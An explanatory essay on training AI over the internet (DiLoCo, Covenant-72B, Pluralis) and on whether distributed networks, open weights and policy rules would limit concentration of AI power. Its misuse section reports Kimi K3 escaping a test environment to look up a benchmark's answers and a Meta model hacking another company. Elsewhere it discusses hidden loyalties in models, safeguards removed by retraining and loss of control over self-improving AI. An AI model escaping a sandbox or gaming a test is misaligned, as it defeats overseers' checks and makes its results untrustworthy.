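Hyperon is still a research platform. SingularityNET has released it to developers and researchers as a place to "experiment and collaborate", as Goertzel told IT Brief Australia. In his 2021 paper, Goertzel acknowledged that nobody had built human-level AI and that no theory could yet guide its designers as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft designers.

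In 2023 Goertzel and his co-authors predicted that large language models "or anything centered on these" would not reach human-level AI. Systems built around language models have improved greatly since then, and Hyperon has no comparable results. Its approach might still prove useful, but for now anyone who wanted to run the strongest AI on a distributed network would have to use language models.

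SingularityNET also seems to have few users. RankmyAI, a directory of AI tools, ranked it between 2,476th and 8,491st in the year to September 2026. That ranking is a crude measure, and payments through the escrow contracts would be a better one because they would show whether customers were buying services or only trading the token.

### Training over ordinary internet links

During AI training, each chip usually processes some text, calculates small changes to the model's parameters and shares them with the other chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that this happens several times a second, which is why companies put the chips in one building with very fast connections.

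In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. The biggest run so far used a descendant of it, which works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, which might be 30 or 500.
3. The site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
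4. The site compresses the update by keeping only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. It saves whatever it left out and adds it to the next update.
5. The sites exchange their updates, average them and apply the average to the original copy. They all have the same model again and can start the next round.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and, for the fourth step, sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for the full update. The compressed version is therefore about 146 times smaller, and most of it consists of positions.

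### The bandwidth arithmetic

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. One full copy is 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits, so sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the results are:

| When a site sends its update | Computing time per round | Sending time per round | Share of time spent computing |
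|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, uncompressed | 10 seconds | 27 minutes | 0.6% |
| After 500 steps, uncompressed | 83 minutes | 27 minutes | 76% |
| After 30 steps, compressed as above | 5 minutes | 22 seconds | 93% |
| After 500 steps, compressed as above | 83 minutes | 22 seconds | 99.6% |

Exchanging updates after every step is unworkable, but exchanging them every few hundred steps is practical even without compression. The table covers only sending. Each site also has to receive the other sites' updates, which takes longer as more sites join unless the updates are combined on the way.

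Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged full updates after every step.

Experiments confirm that the shortcuts work. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network, almost exactly the case in the table. In Google's simulation of eight data centres, the newest version of DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The Google models that Douillard's team trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained ones.

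Spreading a training run across eight sites instead of one lowers the model's quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same quality. Nobody has tried a run with that many sites, so the extra compute needed could be quite different.

### Smaller computers, and the work that is easiest to share

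With DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. One alternative is to split the model across computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) at the company Pluralis Research did this in *Agora*, dividing an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages. Each volunteer's computer held one stage, processed what it received from the previous stage and passed the result on. Compression cut the traffic between stages about a hundredfold.

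The 330 contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, they joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as training on Nvidia's H100 chips in a data centre, and the model was almost as good as a centrally trained one.

Splitting the model also means that no contributor has a complete copy to sell or publish. Avraham and colleagues hope this will let contributors own a model collectively and earn money from it. But a single program, the Authorizer, controlled which computers could join, and Pluralis's own servers saved the training progress. Pluralis could presumably have assembled the whole model, so contributors still had to trust the company.

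*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes another way to save memory. The model is made up of many "experts", sections that each handle part of the work, and each computer trains only some of them. Sixteen separate graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each were enough to train a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the initial training. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Computers can generate these attempts without communicating with one another, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model in 2025. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much compute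 as training on them.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model that anyone has finished training from scratch over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The compute figures below use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where random guessing would score about 25%.

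| Model | Where it trained | Participants | Compute (10^22 operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B (Prime Intellect) | Internet | Up to 14 sites at once | 6 | 32.7% |
| Consilience, 40B (Nous Research) | Internet | Approved sites only | 29 | 24.2% |
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 330 contributors | 2.6 | Not reported |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | At least 70 in all, up to 20 at once | 48 | 67.1% |
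| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | Data centre | One company | 84 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is a big improvement on earlier models trained over the internet, one of which did no better than guessing. It matched Llama 2 with little more than half the compute. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so the best internet-trained model was more than two and a half years behind even a freely available one. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 26.3% in mathematics, compared with 10.7% for Llama 2's chat version, but it scored lower on a test of varied reasoning problems.

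The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

Anyone could apply to take part, but each site needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a server with eight costs several hundred thousand dollars. The project therefore spread training among small companies and wealthy enthusiasts more than among the general public.

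It also depended on central services. A validator scored each update by how much it improved the model's text predictions, and chose which to include. This protected the model from cheating, such as copying other people's work to collect a reward. The updates travelled through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company.

The other pioneers have partly moved away from training models from scratch. According to its announcement *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research took a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance and trained it further over the internet. The company reports in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that the version it trained on 24 internet-linked nodes did better than one it trained conventionally. This suggests that distance between nodes needn't reduce quality in this later stage of training, at least with a couple of dozen nodes.

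Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* moved further back towards centralisation. The company trained this 106-billion-parameter model on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia chips, starting from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. INTELLECT-2 had spread out the finishing work, but it also started from an existing model, made by Alibaba. In both cases, the expensive first stage of training took place inside a large company.

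### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Covenant-72B used a similar amount of compute to those internet runs. Frontier training compute had recently been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the gap between these internet runs and the largest frontier runs would now be close to 10,000-fold.

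The compute used for internet training had been growing faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Nous Research's 2025 run, so growth seems to have slowed.

Getting enough chips is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Epoch AI thinks existing methods could probably support a frontier-sized training run, but that independent projects are unlikely to assemble enough chips for one this decade. Covenant's network had about 1/300 of the computing power of one of the largest data centres.

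Two older projects give an idea of what might be possible:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly enough for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The machines themselves are useless for training AI, but the same money could pay for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model in late 2025.

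Bitcoin attracted far more equipment because it pays the people who supply it. An AI network would need a similar source of income, which is harder to find if the finished model is given away. Most of the world's AI chips also already belong to companies that can earn money from them in other ways. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips worldwide, and the largest single site had less than 2% of them. There are therefore plenty of chips outside any one data centre, but a distributed network could use them only if their owners were willing to lend them.

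### Who controls a network that pays in tokens

Covenant-72B's contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a token called TAO for supplying computing power and doing other AI work. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task, and Covenant AI ran several of them.

According to Fortune (2025), the investment firm Polychain held around $200 million of TAO in 2024, Digital Currency Group around $100 million and Dao5 $50 million. Large holdings matter because locking up tokens behind a validator gives it more influence over who gets rewards.

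Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project* (2026). Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said the promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie" and called Bittensor's decentralisation "theatre". The price of Bittensor's token fell 15%, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

Dare accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away its moderation rights and selling tokens to pressure it. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments (The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). Blockchain records could help settle the claims about payments and token sales, but they wouldn't show who has informal influence over the network's developers, which may matter just as much.

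The quarrel separated the team that organised the largest internet training run from the network that had paid the run's contributors. The model remained available, because Covenant AI had already published its weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely.

### Many agents working together

A network might also become very capable without training a new model. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, could divide up and solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. One agent might collect a company's accounts, another write software to analyse them and a third look for mistakes. In December 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the general intelligence that could emerge from such cooperation "patchwork AGI".

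How much this helps depends on the task. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal research test. The system also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain came from using more compute. Later that year, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT found that agents with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every team of agents they tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

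A large team of agents can still belong entirely to one company. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K2.5, which could direct up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate 1,500 tool calls, according to S&P Global (2026). All the sub-agents ran on Moonshot's model, and a single customer could control the whole team.

Agents with different owners need a common way to communicate. In April 2025, Google published an open standard that lets agents advertise their abilities and call one another. It handed the standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, two months later, and added a standard for payments in September. Together, the two standards do much of what SingularityNET set out to do, without requiring its token.

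Neither standard affects who owns the underlying models. Suppose 1,000 small companies own agents that trade with one another, and 600 of those companies rent the same model from one developer. Ownership of the agents is widely spread, but the developer could raise prices for all 600 companies at once or cut them off. A government could also cut them off. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, any agent that relied on it would have stopped working until its owner found a replacement.

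Using models from several developers would reduce this dependence. Open-weight models would reduce it further, though they lag behind the best closed ones, and the companies would still rely on a large developer such as Moonshot or Alibaba for the next version. To own that version, they would have to train it together. The largest model anyone has trained that way is Covenant-72B.

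## Judging whether a distributed network would reduce concentration

Existing networks are far too small to show what would happen if people built superintelligence this way. The case for trying rests mostly on four premises:

1. No single owner can command a distributed network.
2. New abilities reach many parties at about the same time.
3. Those parties can check one another, so nobody can dominate the rest.
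4. Many people share the gains.

If all four premises hold, nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody has a lead to entrench. The third premise matters most, because a network could share its profits unevenly and still prevent a takeover as long as its members could resist one another.

### What the advocates want

Goertzel wants to distribute nearly every layer of the AI system. A summary of one of his talks, published by the Lifeboat Foundation, describes Hyperon running on community-owned chips, with tokens used to coordinate the work, so that no single company can capture the result.

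Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, puts more weight on defence. Since 2023 he has argued for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and clean indoor air. He wants these to be decentralised too, because a central protector could decide who deserves protection.

Mark Zuckerberg argues for the third premise in detail in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do now. Similarly, a single superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such AI, people would use it to repair their systems. Zuckerberg also argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict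 and it would have to favour some over others. Unlike the lawyer example, this argument doesn't depend on how expensive AI is to run.

Goertzel thinks Zuckerberg is offering something much weaker than a distributed network, because if every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, people get access to the AI but no power over it. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes Goertzel comparing this to "home ownership in a company town." Zuckerberg's plan mainly serves the second premise, while Goertzel's also aims at the first.

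Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, shares the goal but describes the biggest obstacle to it. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who hoped that small, cheap computers would take power away from the owners of large ones. The personal computer gave them much of what they wanted. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because making it more intelligent takes more chips, data and electricity. The few parties that can afford such systems might capture all the economic value.

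Barak worries that concentration could be the default, but he doesn't think it is inevitable. People and legislators can still give up some efficiency or safety to keep power divided. He thinks they have to build this division into AI from the start, because whoever held central control might never hand it over.

### Testing the premises against the cost of compute

A participant can dominate a network without a majority of the votes. Suppose one company supplies 60% of the chips for a joint training run. If it leaves, the others will need two and a half times as long to train the next model, so they will probably accept many of its demands. If ten companies each supply 10%, losing one lengthens the training by only 11%. The first premise therefore depends much more on how evenly the chips are divided among members than on the number of members.

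Members who dislike how someone runs the network can still leave, and they can take a copy of the weights if those are public. This protects them from losing the model they already have, but it doesn't help them build the next version, which they may not be able to afford.

The second premise has a similar weakness, because parties with identical models can have very different amounts of AI. Suppose 1,000 parties have the same weights, but one owns 40% of the computing power and the rest share the other 60% equally. The largest party can then run over 600 times as many copies as any other.

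Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and sell extra compute by auction, which he says would direct capacity to whatever people find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people can pay. A drug company that expects to earn $1,000 from an hour of computing will outbid a student who has $10. The free version may still be an excellent tutor for the student, but it won't let the student act as a check on the drug company.

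A bigger problem for the third premise, which Zuckerberg acknowledges, is that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then produce more intelligence than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute.

It is easy to work out how small that fraction could be. If a developer has a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *r* times as much work from each chip as everyone else, it matches them all when *rs* = 1 − *s*, so *s* = 1/(1 + *r*):

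| Work per chip, compared with everyone else | Share of compute needed to match everyone else combined |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |

Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and others build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. This works only if the compute used for the public gets the improvements soon. If a developer doubles its efficiency every month and passes each improvement on after three months, it is always eight times as efficient as everyone else and needs only 11% of the total compute to match all of them combined. With a one-month delay, it needs 33%.

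He also suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and balance one another. That would be much better than only one laboratory reaching it, but the balance would depend on a few large companies. Billions of users would have to hope those companies stayed evenly matched and didn't cooperate against them.

The third premise also assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. This is fairly plausible for software, where one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the repair. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, points out that open-source software already supports most of the internet and critical American military systems. Biology may be different. In a statement by Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable AI could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials,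 while defences would take several years at best. Even if almost everyone with such an AI used it carefully, they might not be able to protect themselves from one person who misused it.

As for the fourth premise, publishing a model would push its price down towards the cost of running it, and customers would gain a lot. If chips were scarce, however, their owners could raise rents and keep part of what the developer used to earn. A distributed network would share the gains widely only if ownership of the chips was spread out too, or if governments taxed the owners. (Public shareholding is another way to share them.)

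Compute therefore weakens all four premises, but distribution would still have some value. One person would find it harder to take control of ten large participants than of a single company, and a country with its own copy of a good model is harder to threaten. How long these benefits would last depends mainly on how fast AI improves itself, since a participant with many chips and a short head start could outgrow the network meant to restrain it.

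### Misuse, and what Moonshot removed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks openly releasing AI smarter than people would be "astonishingly reckless". In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) explains that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards through further training. Sometimes they don't need to because a version without safeguards has leaked, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B before Meta released the model with safeguards.

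Moonshot tried to limit the danger of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
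| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, presumably because general programming skill also helps with hacking. Anyone who wanted a model that was slightly better at hacking could download DeepSeek's instead, so removing the material from one developer's model achieves little unless other developers do the same.

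Leaving knowledge out of a model is probably more robust than teaching the model to refuse, because to restore it an attacker has to find the missing material and train a model of about 3 trillion parameters on it, which takes a lot of hardware. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in British and American government tests. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Defenders with access to those models therefore had some time to find and fix flaws before an open model could exploit them.

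A developer can also attach legal conditions to open weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence. A licence can deter a company that fears being sued, but it won't stop a criminal.

The greatest drawback may be that nobody can withdraw an open model that misbehaves. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating monopoly as the main danger when it is also unclear whether people can control these systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

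Aguirre goes further, arguing that if many people had highly autonomous AI, it would be nearly impossible to stop some of it from improving itself. Other AI might contain it, but people would have to give the defending AI so much authority that they could lose control of it as well. This objection doesn't apply if AI stays obedient, but the objection about misuse still does, because criminals could use obedient AI too.

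### More racing, and fewer places to stop

A developer with close rivals can't easily slow down. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and a developer with a one-month lead would fall behind.

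Distribution would make the leads even shorter. Cotra thinks keeping several companies at the same level would reduce concentration but leave each of them less room for safety work. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and worries about delaying American models by a month.

Rules that bind everyone could remove some of this pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. All five are easier to apply to a few companies than to a distributed network.

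Tests and risk assessments could work for open models if developers had to complete them before releasing the weights. Anthropic wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but doesn't want to ban open weights. Once the weights are public, however, someone can retrain the model, and the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

Evaluators would have trouble knowing where to examine a distributed network. At Anthropic they can question staff and study internal data, but the people who train a model over a network may live in dozens of countries and never meet. Evaluators could watch a central service that admits participants or combines their updates. The largest training run over the internet had such a service, but Goertzel would like to remove these central points.

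Publishing model weights would weaken the speed limit most. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. Anthropic is starting with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company can restrict access to its new model and let an evaluator check the records. If it publishes the weights on the first day, the limit works only if everyone who downloads them also waits, and no evaluator can check them all.

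A distributed network would also make it harder to decide who should pay for accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. If 300 volunteers trained a model, a stranger modified it and a third party used it in an attack, a court might struggle to divide the blame, and most of the people involved couldn't pay much.

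But enforcement is easier as long as frontier training takes enormous numbers of chips, because a government can focus on the few organisations that have them. Aguirre would build limits on computation into the chips, which is feasible because so few companies make them. In 2025, Buterin suggested something similar for emergencies. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a weekly approval, and each approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could buy an exemption.

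Supporters of distribution face an awkward trade-off. Today's volunteer networks can't train frontier models, so they do little to reduce concentration or obstruct regulators. If they found a way to match the frontier with scattered, ordinary hardware, they would become a serious check on the leading companies but would also be very hard to slow down.

Pacing could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warns instead that a testing agency would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). Karpf's objection is a good reason to have public authorities set the pace and let outsiders check the results,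 but a weaker reason to have no limit, since an unrestricted race also tends to favour whoever has the most chips.

### Measures that fall short of a full network

The first of two rules Cotra proposes for the leading companies would make them sell outsiders any model they use internally. If Anthropic's researchers had an AI that could design better chips, a rival, a university or the German government could buy it too. This would help others keep up, and overseers would know what the company was capable of.

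The company could get round the rule by charging a prohibitive price or offering very little capacity, so the rule would need a price limit and a guaranteed amount of compute for buyers. The rule would also conflict with efforts to keep dangerous models away from the public. Selling the full version only to vetted buyers would reduce the danger, but somebody would have to choose them. If the rule were combined with Amodei's waiting period, the buyers would have to wait too, or a rival could use the developer's newest model for AI research before the developer could.

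Cotra's second rule would make companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. Such a model should refuse to help its maker plant a backdoor in an army's robots. The rule wouldn't reduce lawful profits, and it would offer little protection from a ruler who could rewrite the law. One commenter on Cotra's post expects governments to at least partly take over AI companies, which would let the executive branch decide much of what the models learn to obey.

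Teaching models to respect courts and constitutional limits would help more than teaching them to accept whatever an official calls the law. But anyone with the weights and enough hardware could train this obedience out of a model, so the rule would work much better for closed models than open ones. Cotra says both of her rules would need an independent party to check that companies followed them.

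Legislatures and courts also need AI as good as the executive's. Zuckerberg wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can repair critical systems early. If only the executive received them, a head of government would have the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Congress could require companies to supply its own staff and the courts at the same time as the executive, on separate computers and under contracts that the president couldn't cancel. The executive shouldn't be able to read what they ask the models, since a legislator might be investigating the executive.

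Equal access would cost little compared with building a frontier model, but legislators would have to keep paying for people who know how to use that access. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology for more than 20 years.

Governments can also buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model independently has a 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. Going from one supplier to four reduces the chance that every model is compromised from 5% to 1 in 160,000, but raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 5% to 19%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if no model can do serious damage alone, for example because two of them have to approve any order to armed robots. The real chances wouldn't be fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and sometimes start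 from the same open model.

Having several AI suppliers limits a company's power over a government more than it limits the government's power over companies. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because other companies were willing to sell it AI. Courts and legislatures would still have to restrain the government as a buyer.

Finally, a developer could sell a model first and publish its weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it waited only 12 days. A one-year delay would give banks and power companies much more time to fix flaws the model could find, and the developer could use the year's sales to pay for its next model. The delay would help less in biology if defences take several years to build.

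### What each measure would spread

These judgements assume that compute remains about as concentrated as it is now.

| Measure | Economic advantage | Political advantage | Geopolitical advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully distributed network | Spreads some, but owners of many chips gain most | Makes capture by one person harder | Helps countries that have chips | Misuse, racing and no clear place to stop |
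| Immediate open release | Lowers prices for users | Gives opponents and small institutions their own AI | Gives other countries a model nobody can cut off | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |
| Delayed open release | Lowers prices later | Gives the same groups older AI | Provides a fallback that lags behind | Misuse where defences take longer than the delay |
| Selling models used internally | Spreads a lot if prices are limited | Shows overseers what a company has | Helps only if foreigners can buy | Faster copying and wider access to dangerous abilities |
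| Training models to obey the law | Changes little | Restrains company heads, and rulers who can't rewrite the law | Changes little | Inspections, and refusals when a model misreads the law |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | Changes little | Strengthens checks on the executive | Changes little | Staff, compute and more copies to protect |
| Buying from several suppliers | Divides government spending | Weakens any one company's hold on the state | Helps if the suppliers are in different countries | Duplicate testing, and more systems that could fail |
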